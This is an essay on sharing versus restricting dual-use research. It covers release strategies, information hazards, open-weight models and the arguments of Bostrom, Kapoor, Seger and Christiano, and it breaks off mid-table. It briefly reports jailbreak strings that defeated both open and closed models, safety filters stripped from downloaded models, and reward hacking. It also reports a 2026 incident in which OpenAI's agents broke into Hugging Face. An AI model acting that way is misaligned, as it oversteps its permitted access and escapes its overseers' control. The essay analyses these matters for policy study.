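# Sharing or Restricting Dual-Use Research, and the Case for Sharing While Safeguards Are Built

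## What dual-use research is, and what the dispute is about

Dual-use research is research whose results people can use both for benefit and for serious harm. The standard example is the study of nuclear fission, which led to power stations and to the atomic bomb. In biology, researchers who wanted to learn which genetic changes would signal a coming pandemic altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between mammals. The altered virus might itself have caused a pandemic. In AI, the company Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws that the software's developers did not know about. An attacker could use such a model to break into computers, and a defender could use it to fix the flaws.

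The definition, read loosely, covers almost everything, even kitchen knives, so regulators also consider how serious the harm could be. In the Federal Register (2014), the US government defined a subset called dual-use research of concern as life-sciences research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied, with consequences grave enough to merit special attention. A new policy replaced the existing rules on such research in July 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness office. The policy (United States Government, 2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous, for instance by helping it spread or resist treatment. The ban doesn't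 cover purely computational work, such as designing a new agent in software, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part.

The policy relies on scientists to judge whether their own proposals fall under it, but many researchers may not fully recognize when their work has dual-use potential, according to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026).

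### What there is to share

A researcher with a dangerous result can share part of it and withhold the rest. The parts differ in what they let a recipient do.

| Part | What it lets the recipient do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Know that something is possible and worth trying | A fission reaction can power a bomb |
| Method | Repeat the work, given skill and equipment | A paper on enriching uranium |
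| Data | Skip the labor of collecting it | The genetic sequence of a pathogen |
| Code | Run or adapt a procedure without writing it | The program that trains a language model |
| Model weights | Run and alter a finished AI model without paying to train it | A downloadable language model |
| Hosted use | Put requests to a system that stays on its owner's computers | A chatbot on a website |

The owner can cut off hosted use at any time. Nobody can reliably recall the other five.

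Publishing a scientific insight, code or model weights helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but would not have found it alone. An insight helps highly skilled groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since highly skilled ones could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

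Developers can also choose when to release their work and to whom. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) lists options for machine learning. A developer can release something immediately, on a fixed date, after periodic reviews of the risk, or after an outside event, such as another group publishing the same technique. The audience might be the public, anyone who asks and passes a check, people an auditor has cleared to a given safety level, or a group of research organizations that trust one another. These options combine freely, so a laboratory could publish an idea today, give the code to vetted colleagues next spring and never release the data. For AI systems, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from fully closed, where outsiders may not know that the system exists, to fully open, where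 anyone can download every component, including the training data.

### Terms for the risk

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen a data hazard because the danger comes from the specific details. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without such details. For example, a capable team may need little more than the knowledge that a fission bomb works in order to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to published facts. Adversaries must search through many possible ways to do harm to find the effective ones, and a prominent warning or a clumsy attempt at censorship can shorten that search.

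The offense-defense balance of a piece of knowledge is whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Details of a software flaw often favor defenders, because the software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. A centrifuge blueprint favors attackers because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, it does not help anyone build a better bunker. Door locks, which they also discuss, fall somewhere between. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. The balance covers only security, so a publication that helps attackers more may still be worth having for its benefits to science or the economy.

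Substitute access is an actor's ability to get an equivalent result by another route if a piece of research is withheld. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried that it produced offensive text, so they released the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but determined users could find replacement code online. A state's intelligence service may have substitute access where a lone amateur does not. Researchers may also argue that somebody else will publish the same result soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that argument out of the decision, because every group in a field can make it about the next group. They advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

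Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed it as the measure for openly released AI models, with closed models and older tools such as web search as the baseline. If a model only repeats instructions that anyone can find with a quick web search, its marginal risk is low, even if the instructions look alarming. But each release changes the baseline by adding to what people can already do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a series of increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large increase in total risk.

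### Terms for ways of releasing

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call these models "open source," but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish the two terms because most developers don't release the training data or the training pipeline. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't undo the release.

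Staged release means releasing something in steps and reviewing the effects between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, releasing four successively larger versions over nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

Under structured access, people use a system through an interface that the developer controls and can monitor or withdraw. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order work on the same principle, screening each order for anything that could go into a weapon before supplying the DNA. Shevlane prefers structured access to selective publication, arguing that a person given "how-to" knowledge either knows too little to use the technology at all or knows enough to use it for anything.

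Three narrower terms recur in the debate. Coordinated disclosure, a custom in computer security, means reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it, then to the public after an agreed delay. A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders have a capability or finding before the public does. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* opened one in April 2026, when the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology and security firms and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, but did not release it generally. Data exclusion means leaving hazardous data, such as detailed papers on dangerous viruses, out of a model's training set to limit what the model can do.

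### The three positions

One camp holds that researchers should publish dual-use results by default, along with the data, code and weights, and that anyone who wants to withhold something must justify it. Its members expect defenders to gain from openness, and they distrust the few organizations that would otherwise be in control.

A second camp would restrict dangerous results to responsible holders, meaning actors fit to keep or control them. These might be government laboratories or companies with strong security. The public would receive the vaccine or the repaired program but never see the dangerous results themselves. The dispute is partly about who counts as a responsible holder and who decides.

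The third position is sharing with safeguards. Its supporters want the developers best able to handle a dangerous result to disclose it, in part or in stages, while building protections against its misuse. Unlike the second camp, they still aim for disclosure, but at a pace that depends on the protections. A related idea is that cautious developers should reach dangerous results first. According to *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, Anthropic set out to build frontier models so that a safety-focused laboratory would be the first to encounter the most dangerous capabilities and could lead in mitigating them. This is a reason for such a laboratory to do the research, but it doesn't settle how much the laboratory should disclose.

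A person can consistently favor publishing software flaws and restricting pathogen research if the offense-defense balance differs between the two. Another option is not to do the research at all. The 2026 US policy takes this approach to dangerous gain-of-function work, and so tries to settle the question before there are any results to share.

### Questions of value and questions of fact

The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a 2018 statement of principles, contains both sides of the quarrel. One principle calls for restricting public dissemination where misuse of an AI system would endanger public health or safety and is likely to occur. Another calls for AI research to remain open and accessible to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, started from this conflict and asked what people on either side of it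 disagree about. Their list has four entries:

- Values. Some people prize openness for its own sake and will oppose any restriction on principle.
- Beliefs about risks. People differ on how much damage misuse would do, and on how much damage secrecy would do by concentrating control in a few wealthy groups and nations.
- Beliefs about efficacy. Skeptics think that withholding achieves little, because another group will develop and release the same thing. Others think that even a delay helps if defenders use the time.
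- Beliefs about future needs. If far more dangerous systems are coming soon, it makes sense to build careful habits of publication early.

Whittlestone and Ovadya suspect that most of the disagreement comes from the three kinds of belief, and that few people are divided by basic values alone. The debate about future needs has changed since 2019, when they wrote and those needs still lay ahead. By 2026, a model could find serious flaws in every major operating system.

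Still, even perfect information would leave at least two questions unanswered. One is who should hold power. Restriction lets a small number of organizations control a capability and decide who may use it. Researchers can measure how concentrated that control is, but measurement can't settle how much concentration a society should accept for a given gain in safety. Solaiman adds that deciding what to block is also a value judgment, since cultures differ over which content is harmful.

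People also disagree about how to weigh rare catastrophes. Suppose that publishing a result would certainly save 1,000 lives but carry a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people. The expected loss is 100 million divided by 100,000, or 1,000 lives, the same as the number saved. Even if they agree on these figures, someone who counts only expected lives has no reason to prefer either course, while someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would withhold the result.

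The dispute also involves factual questions, such as who gains more from a given publication, how soon attackers would have got there anyway, whether safeguards hold against people determined to remove them, and whether defenders can use a head start. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists six steps that Kapoor and colleagues set out for approaching such questions about open AI models. An assessor specifies the threat, establishes how large the risk is without the model, examines existing defenses, presents evidence of the added (or marginal) risk, works out how hard it would be to defend against that addition, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies did not clearly assess marginal risk. They concluded that people disagreed partly because studies covered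 different steps under different assumptions. The survey dates from February 2024 and concerned much weaker models than today's, so its findings on particular dangers are more out of date than its method.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the factual questions. Formal models show what follows from assumptions about attackers and defenders, but someone has to supply those assumptions. The histories of nuclear and pathogen research show what secrecy and publication led to in practice, but nobody can rerun them with the opposite policy. The evidence from computer security is closer to measurement, because specialists record when flaws become public, when attackers exploit them and when fixes arrive. Experiments can test directly whether a skilled person can remove the safeguards from an AI model, but they can't show how many criminals would make the effort.

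The record of actual AI releases is the most direct evidence, but it is easy to read too much into a lack of misuse. Ovadya and Whittlestone explain that before a capability does lasting harm, malicious actors have to notice it, turn it into something they can use, and find it worth using. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video, had existed for three years when they wrote, and nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. A lack of misuse in such a case may mean only that the tool is still awkward to use.

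Evidence from one field may also not apply to another. Shevlane and Dafoe warned that AI researchers had borrowed their conclusions about openness from computer security, where fixes are easy to make and spread fast. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, makes a similar point about Project Glasswing. Giving defenders early access suits software because a model that finds flaws helps people fix them almost as readily as it helps people exploit them, but other dangers may need a different response.

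## The arguments for sharing widely and for restricting access

Much of the modern argument about sharing dangerous research concerns AI and took shape around the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the laboratory's first co-chairs, promised to make its work freely available. Critics objected within days, and both sides still use most of the same arguments.

### The case for sharing widely

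Musk gave OpenAI's main reason in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. "The best defense against the misuse of AI," Musk said, was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI." Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), quotes the remark as one of the project's stated motives. In steps, the argument is:

1. Advanced AI will give great power to whoever controls it.
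2. If a small group controls it alone, that group can impose its wishes on everyone else.
3. If many people have it, they can keep one another in check.
4. So developers should put it in as many hands as possible.

Levy asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil." Altman answered that most people are good and that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, but that nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went wrong.

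In *Should AI Be Open?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) disputed the third step, objecting that Musk and Altman took it for granted that people could control the AI they held. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes her designs before she has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on. Openness therefore lets the most careless person in the world decide how soon an AI is used. Alexander conceded that Musk's argument works if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, but said it would fail if AI quickly becomes superhuman (a "hard takeoff") and only careful preparation can keep it under control.

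OpenAI's founders privately accepted part of this. In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, who led the rival laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk the essay and called open-sourcing AI dangerous, according to court documents in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." OpenAI later cited the exchange as evidence that Musk had never expected it to give away its most advanced systems. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes another motive from May 2015, when Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than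 Google to do it first. That is a reason to prefer a different developer, but it doesn't support giving the technology to everyone.

Kapoor and colleagues make a version of the monopoly argument that doesn't depend on superhuman AI. The developer of a closed model decides alone what it will and won't do. As more people get their information through such models, that decision matters to the public. People who can alter a model's weights can change what it does. A dominant model's flaws also affect everything that relies on it. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that threatened a vast number of computers because so many used the same few kinds of processor.

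The best reply to the argument that publishing a model spreads power is that it spreads less than it seems to. Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, agree that the free operating system Linux gave people a real alternative to Windows. But training a leading AI model takes money, computing power and expertise that few groups have. The original developer can also add outsiders' improvements to its own products and hire the people who made them. Seger and colleagues would rather spread control directly, for example through democratically chosen boards or public deliberation about which models to release. Those remedies need a willing company or a government that will compel one, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can use the model without permission.

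Another argument for openness is that outsiders find faults that a developer's limited number of testers miss, and they can test more thoroughly with full access. Seger and colleagues accept much of this, although they favor restricting the most capable models. Some dangerous behavior appears only after someone alters a model's weights, so evaluators need to be able to alter them. Bostrom adds that outsiders may help safety more than performance. Developers quickly learn whether a system works but get much less feedback on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety.

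A developer can give outsiders access to a model without releasing it to everyone. It can let vetted auditors download the weights, or pay members of the public to report faults they find while using the ordinary interface. OpenAI tried the second approach with ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions for $20,000 in prizes, though it said that few revealed anything its own testers had missed. Finding a fault in an open model also doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Safety updates often remove abilities, so users who want those abilities have a reason not to install them. But a developer that picks its own auditors can pick friendly ones, and Seger and colleagues suggest that an independent body decide who gets access.

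Researchers used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Advocates of sharing and advocates of restriction can both cite this finding, because open weights exposed a weakness that the closed models shared but also made those models easier to attack.

Openness also helps people whom a gatekeeper would leave out. A company has little reason to serve people who can't pay. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Kapoor and colleagues note that hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers and so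 avoid sending confidential data to its developer. A July 2026 Hindustan Times editorial, *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, argues that a nation that depends on a single foreign supplier could lose its AI overnight if another government ordered the supplier to stop.

Seger and colleagues reply that people can benefit from a technology without operating it. A system that discovers drugs might also discover poisons, so it could stay in a controlled laboratory while the drugs go to everyone who needs them. This answer works less well for Māori speech models, which outside laboratories have little reason to build. But a cassava model is hardly dangerous, so examples like it don't show that anyone should publish the most capable models. The argument about foreign suppliers does apply to the most capable models, because a country that fears losing access will want the best ones.

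The scientific argument for sharing is that researchers check findings by repeating the work, and they can't repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has withdrawn. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies regularly retire closed models. Safety filters also block some research, such as simulations of online communities that include abusive speech. If science needs lasting access to its materials, developers should publish them.

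Publishing weights meets only part of this need, because researchers who want to know where a model's biases come from also need the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A developer could also publish the science and withhold the working system. Krakovna (2016) argued in *Clopen AI* that papers and data matter more to research than code does and are less dangerous, since it is hard to rebuild a program from a paper. Rebuilding one gets easier as AI gets better at programming. According to Seger and colleagues, by 2023 language models could write the code needed to run a model from its published weights.

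Forced openness might slow research, because a company that can't profit from an idea has less reason to pay for the work behind it. Bostrom listed some incentives that would remain, including an inventor's head start and the appeal to talented researchers of working where they can publish. He was unsure whether requiring openness would speed up or slow down AI development, but he thought a laboratory that voluntarily shared its basic research would probably speed it up.

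### The case for restricting access

According to the argument from irreversibility, a developer who is unsure whether release is safe should wait, because nobody can recall a published result and some dangers, possibly severe ones, come to light only after release. Seger and colleagues report that users sometimes discover new abilities in a model many months after its release. Users may also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Anyone could disable the safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Even limited sharing can lead to irreversible public release. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but the weights leaked to the public a week later.

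Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that the power to withdraw a model is worth much. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) observes that a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and says that the attackers who worry Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were never customers. This goes too far, because an attacker who wants to use a closed model has to become a customer, steal the weights or find a substitute. How strong Krikorian's point is depends on how good the substitutes are. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If so, a closed developer controls a new capability for about four months before an attacker can download something similar, and that delay is useful if defenders can take advantage of it.

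Waiting also does irreversible harm. Bostrom mentions the estimated 1.2 million people who die on the roads each year, a number that self-driving vehicles might eventually reduce. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their risk assessment method leaves out what society loses when a developer doesn't release a model.

Another argument for restriction is that where attack is much easier than defense, one bad actor is enough to cause great harm, and wide release increases the number of people who might be that actor. Bostrom imagines a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and could devastate the natural environment, while protection against it is too expensive. Suppose *n* people can make it and each has an independent chance *p* of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the risk is about 1 percent with 100 people and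 about 63 percent with 10,000. Altman's answer about Dr. Evil fails in this case because the risk is this high even if nearly all of them are decent. The problem remains even when everyone means well, since any one of several researchers can publish on a mistaken judgment (the "unilateralist's curse").

Critics can reply that *n* should include only people who could carry out the attack. A language model may describe a dangerous pathogen accurately, but Kapoor and colleagues note that a lack of information may not be what stops most attackers. They also found that the danger varied with the kind of misuse. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, as long as defenders kept better access to the best tools. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made these much easier to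 produce, had already harmed victims, and could run on an ordinary phone, which made it impractical to stop them from spreading.

### Bostrom on openness and the race to build AI

Restriction may also protect a leading developer's ability to slow down, according to Bostrom, who examined what openness would mean for AI that far exceeds human intelligence. In his account, a laboratory can be more or less open about its findings, code, data, safety methods, goals and systems' abilities. Even the most open laboratories of 2017 could have been more open, for instance by installing webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow their meetings.

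He judges each kind of openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that whoever gains power from such systems uses it for the common good. A laboratory could solve the control problem but not the political one if it built a system that reliably obeyed a tyrant.

Openness about science and code makes the race closer, because competitors with the same methods differ only in computing power and data. Suppose a laboratory has a working system and needs six more months to design, build and test the means of controlling it. With a year's lead, it can stop and do that work. If rivals are a few weeks behind, stopping hands the lead to whichever of them is willing to go on without adequate safeguards, and the more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will be.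 A close race also makes it harder for a developer to use a safe system that performs worse. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can use it and stay ahead. So if safety takes time or reduces performance, and openness shortens leads, openness makes an uncontrolled system more likely.

One reply is that a leader may not use its lead to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that developers must slow the pace at which they improve AI. A month later *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, noted that Anthropic had reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it under terms it couldn't cancel. The article argued that such commitments, along with the demands of public shareholders, would discourage any pause, even one that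 the company's own safety researchers recommended. Another reply, from Bostrom himself, is that developers have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed if they believe they will share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race. An early, binding commitment to openness could help convince them that they will.

The effect of openness on the political problem is less certain. Bostrom agrees with Musk that openness makes a monopoly by one developer less likely, but he gives an example in which it helps a small group take control. Suppose building advanced AI requires several key ideas, and researchers find each one by luck and effort. Over a given period, a lone researcher has roughly a 10 percent chance of finding any particular idea, and a team of ten has a 63 percent chance. If one idea is missing, the team is between six and seven times as likely as the lone researcher to complete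 the system. If five are missing and each group must find them all itself, the team is about 13,000 times as likely. Open research gives everyone most of the missing ideas, so the lone researcher has a realistic chance of supplying the last one. If the obstacle is computing power instead, openness favors those who can buy the most of it, chiefly existing governments and large companies. Given how much AI companies now spend on computing, this second case seems closer to the present situation.

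Bostrom was also not persuaded that many AIs would keep one another in check. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that once shared the planet. AIs that share a design may share a flaw, and open code makes shared designs more likely. They might also interact in ways that nobody foresees, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 "flash crash" of the US stock market. He granted that the idea could work if the AIs had different goals, no coalition of them could seize control, and they competed for human customers as companies do. Even then, people would probably need a state strong enough to make the AIs obey the law. Without one, people might be in the position of the small principalities of 17th-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a powerful neighbor and hope that it won.

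Bostrom reaches a different verdict on each kind of openness:

| What a laboratory is open about | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, risky near the end of the race | Spreads benefits now, but later removes the leader's option to slow down |
| Safety methods and risks | Good, if it reveals little else | Lets outsiders with fewer biases contribute |
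| Abilities and forecasts | Mixed | Helps society prepare, but may intensify the race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Builds trust and favors projects whose aims many people share |

The first row suggests that a laboratory should share its work at first and restrict access later, much as Sutskever had proposed. But this plan undermines Musk's reason for openness, because a laboratory that keeps the right to stop sharing can't credibly promise to share advanced AI with everyone. Whether to share code also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, which gives someone who cares mainly about people alive today a strong reason to want powerful AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight will care more about avoiding a catastrophe that would prevent those generations from existing.

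Krakovna suggested that developers could publish the part of an AI's source code that specifies its goal and withhold the part that makes it good at achieving that goal. The public could then judge the goal without being able to run the system. This proposal suited the systems researchers expected in 2016 better than it suits today's language models, whose behavior depends on weights that nobody can read as instructions.

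### Where Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Bostrom

Kapoor and colleagues take a more favorable view of openness partly because they assess the marginal risk of models that already exist and explicitly set aside the possibility of an AI takeover. Bostrom is mainly concerned with the last months before superhuman AI. Someone could therefore accept the 2024 finding of low added risk in one area and still want to close the most advanced laboratories.

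The two works do disagree about whether openness makes AI systems more diverse. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same system, because users adapt them in different ways. Bostrom expects openness to make systems more alike, because developers copy one another's code. Both could be right, since customized versions of one model may behave differently in daily use and still share a hidden flaw. Keeping models closed doesn't guarantee diversity either, as shown by the strings of characters that defeated both open and closed models.

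They also differ over who has the burden of proof. In an assessment of marginal risk, those who want to restrict a model must show that its release would add to the danger, whereas under the argument from irreversibility, those who want to release it must show that it is safe enough. When the evidence is thin, the choice of who must prove their case can decide the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their method can't account for risks that nobody has thought of, and the argument from irreversibility is mostly about those.

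### The dispute in 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models so far, and some US officials called for limits on access to Chinese models. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google responded by signing an open letter that urged policymakers not to restrict open weights (News Anyway, *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant*, 2026). Although OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it would be "very, very bad" for one company or government to control AI, and that trading liberty for safety had always proved a loss in the long run.

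Supporters of openness can now cite a figure for the concentration that Musk feared. Three providers handle about 88 percent of US companies' use of AI models through paid interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a company that develops open-weight models. Other supporters also have commercial interests in openness. The Hindustan Times notes that Nvidia sells more widely if many small developers need chips, and that Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. The arguments for openness may still be right, but these interests make a long list of signatures weak evidence for them.

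Anthropic was the only major frontier laboratory that neither signed the letter nor publicly supported it. Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path." By July 2026, according to Hindustan Times, he rejected a ban and called unrestricted models a public good. He wanted mandatory safety testing, controls on chip exports and action against companies that train cheap models on a rival's answers. The editorial replied that these measures favor companies that already own a lot of computing power. Amodei's position is less restrictive than the one Seger and colleagues argued for in 2023, and his support for mandatory testing brings it closer to sharing with safeguards.

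A dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department raised doubts about relying on a responsible holder to control access. Mounk discusses it with Ball, a former White House adviser, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. Anthropic's contract barred the department from using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or for weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. Officials wanted looser terms, but Anthropic refused to drop either limit. The department then labeled Claude a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for companies such as China's Huawei. Supporters of openness can cite this as proof that a government may try to take over any capability that a single company holds. Supporters of restriction can answer that the department could have used an open-weight model for either purpose without asking anyone. Both are right, and keeping a model closed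 doesn't settle who may use it or for what. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) therefore argues that safeguards must cover risky uses behind closed doors as well as public releases.

### What argument can settle, and what needs evidence

The irreversibility of publication is a reason for a developer to wait only if something useful may happen in the meantime, such as a test, a repair or a new defense. Otherwise the same reasoning would apply again next year, and the developer would never publish anything. Likewise, the danger of monopoly is a reason to spread control, but it doesn't show that publishing a model's weights is the best way to do so.

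CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that many effects of open models are ambiguous or hard to measure. Where evidence is missing, people tend to rely on their existing priorities, but even people with the same priority disagree. Some who put safety first favor open models because more people can inspect them, while others oppose them because more people can misuse them.

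Besides the offense-defense balance and attackers' substitute access, three premises are open to evidence:

- Outsiders find important faults that vetted testers would miss, and users install the repairs.
- Leaders use their lead for safety. If they don't, closing the research protects an option that nobody takes.
- Open release reduces concentration. If computing power decides who leads, publishing weights may change little at the top, however much it helps smaller users.

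## The case for sharing while safeguards are built

Supporters of sharing with safeguards accept that nobody can recall a published result, but they deny that this makes silence safe. If another group will soon find the same thing, a developer that keeps quiet wastes time that other people could have used to prepare. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Other groups will reach the dangerous result anyway.
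2. Careful developers who work at the frontier will learn of it first.
3. Defenders need to know about the result, and perhaps to study it, in order to prepare.
4. A developer can choose what to disclose, to whom and in what order, so that defenders gain more than attackers.
5. Careful developers should therefore disclose the result in a form and order that favors defense.

If nobody else would find the result, the developer could protect everyone by keeping it secret. If a careless group finds it first, the careful group can't give an early warning. If no affordable defense exists, as with Bostrom's hypothetical microorganism, defenders can do little with a warning. And if every useful warning also explains how to cause the harm, the order of disclosure hardly matters.

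If others will catch up, that also limits what careful developers can achieve by being first. When a rival is close behind, secrecy is pointless, but defenders also have little time to act on a warning. The argument for sharing is strongest when the lead is long enough for defenders to act but too short for secrecy to work permanently.

### Christiano on publishing what AI systems can do

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that teams testing whether language models can do dangerous things should publish the tasks they set, the results, and frank accounts of what AI agents did well and badly. An agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. Christiano had helped to start one such team, ARC Evals, which later became the nonprofit METR. He also supported publishing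 small improvements in an agent's design if testers couldn't easily separate them from the results.

His case rests mainly on the claim that developers and governments can't prepare for what they don't know about. A laboratory that underestimates its model won't spend enough on protecting it from theft. Even a cautious laboratory can fail if it wrongly believes, for example, that its model can't tell a test from real use. He expected governments to respond mostly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He thought realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent.

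The same information may also attract investment and help researchers build stronger systems sooner. Christiano's "wild guess" was that the benefits are five to ten times as large as this harm. People who build language models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The people most eager to build faster are also short of chips, money and trained staff, which limits how much extra enthusiasm can speed them up.

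He also argued that speeding up AI now partly slows it later, because researchers will already have made the easy improvements. He guessed that speeding it up by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day. He valued a day later, when safety researchers can study failures in powerful systems, at about two days now, so the later delay would make up for the day lost. But nobody has measured the size of that delay, and he was open to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. Across that range, the net effect runs from a loss of one day to a gain worth about 0.8 of a day now.

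Christiano's argument is better supported when it concerns sharing ideas. Researchers found that language models reason better if they write out their steps before answering. According to Christiano, people discovered this independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. That supports the claim that others will discover an idea even if it isn't shared. Yet he adds that limited access to GPT-3 was part of the reason the technique didn't spread widely at first.

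Later events have weakened one part of Christiano's case. He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI because they worked in steps that people could read. He also expected them to become very useful before they showed serious "reward hacking," in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, called this one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control," according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Today's agents also differ from the ones Christiano described, because developers now train them heavily by trial and error instead of relying on steps that people designed.

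But his estimate of five to ten didn't depend on agents being safe, and what happened after the break-in fits his view of how governments and companies respond. The details of the break-in led to many admissions of similar misbehavior, and by September Altman had promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

### Getting the defense ready first

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technology relative to harmful technology. Suppose a weapon will arrive in ten years and the defense against it in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. Delaying both by five years would not shorten that gap, but research that brings the defense forward by three years would close it without delaying the weapon.

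This version of the argument requires people to judge in advance which research will speed up defenses more than weapons, but it doesn't require careful developers to discover the danger first or anyone to control attackers. Suppose a weapon would arrive in year ten and the defense against it in year twelve. If a finding brings the defense forward by three years but the weapon by four, the weapon arrives in year six and the defense in year nine, so the period of exposure grows from two years to three.

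Better air filters in public buildings are an easy case, because they protect people from a pathogen without helping an attacker. AI is harder, because the same system may be both the danger and the defense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If so, the principle that protection should come first bears more on who should get to use such a system first, and doesn't settle whether a company should build it.

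### Disclosing in tiers

A developer that can separate the evidence of a danger from the means of causing it can publish the evidence and guard the means. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, compares this to the way drug companies publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not the method of making the drug. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for AI safety research:

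| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
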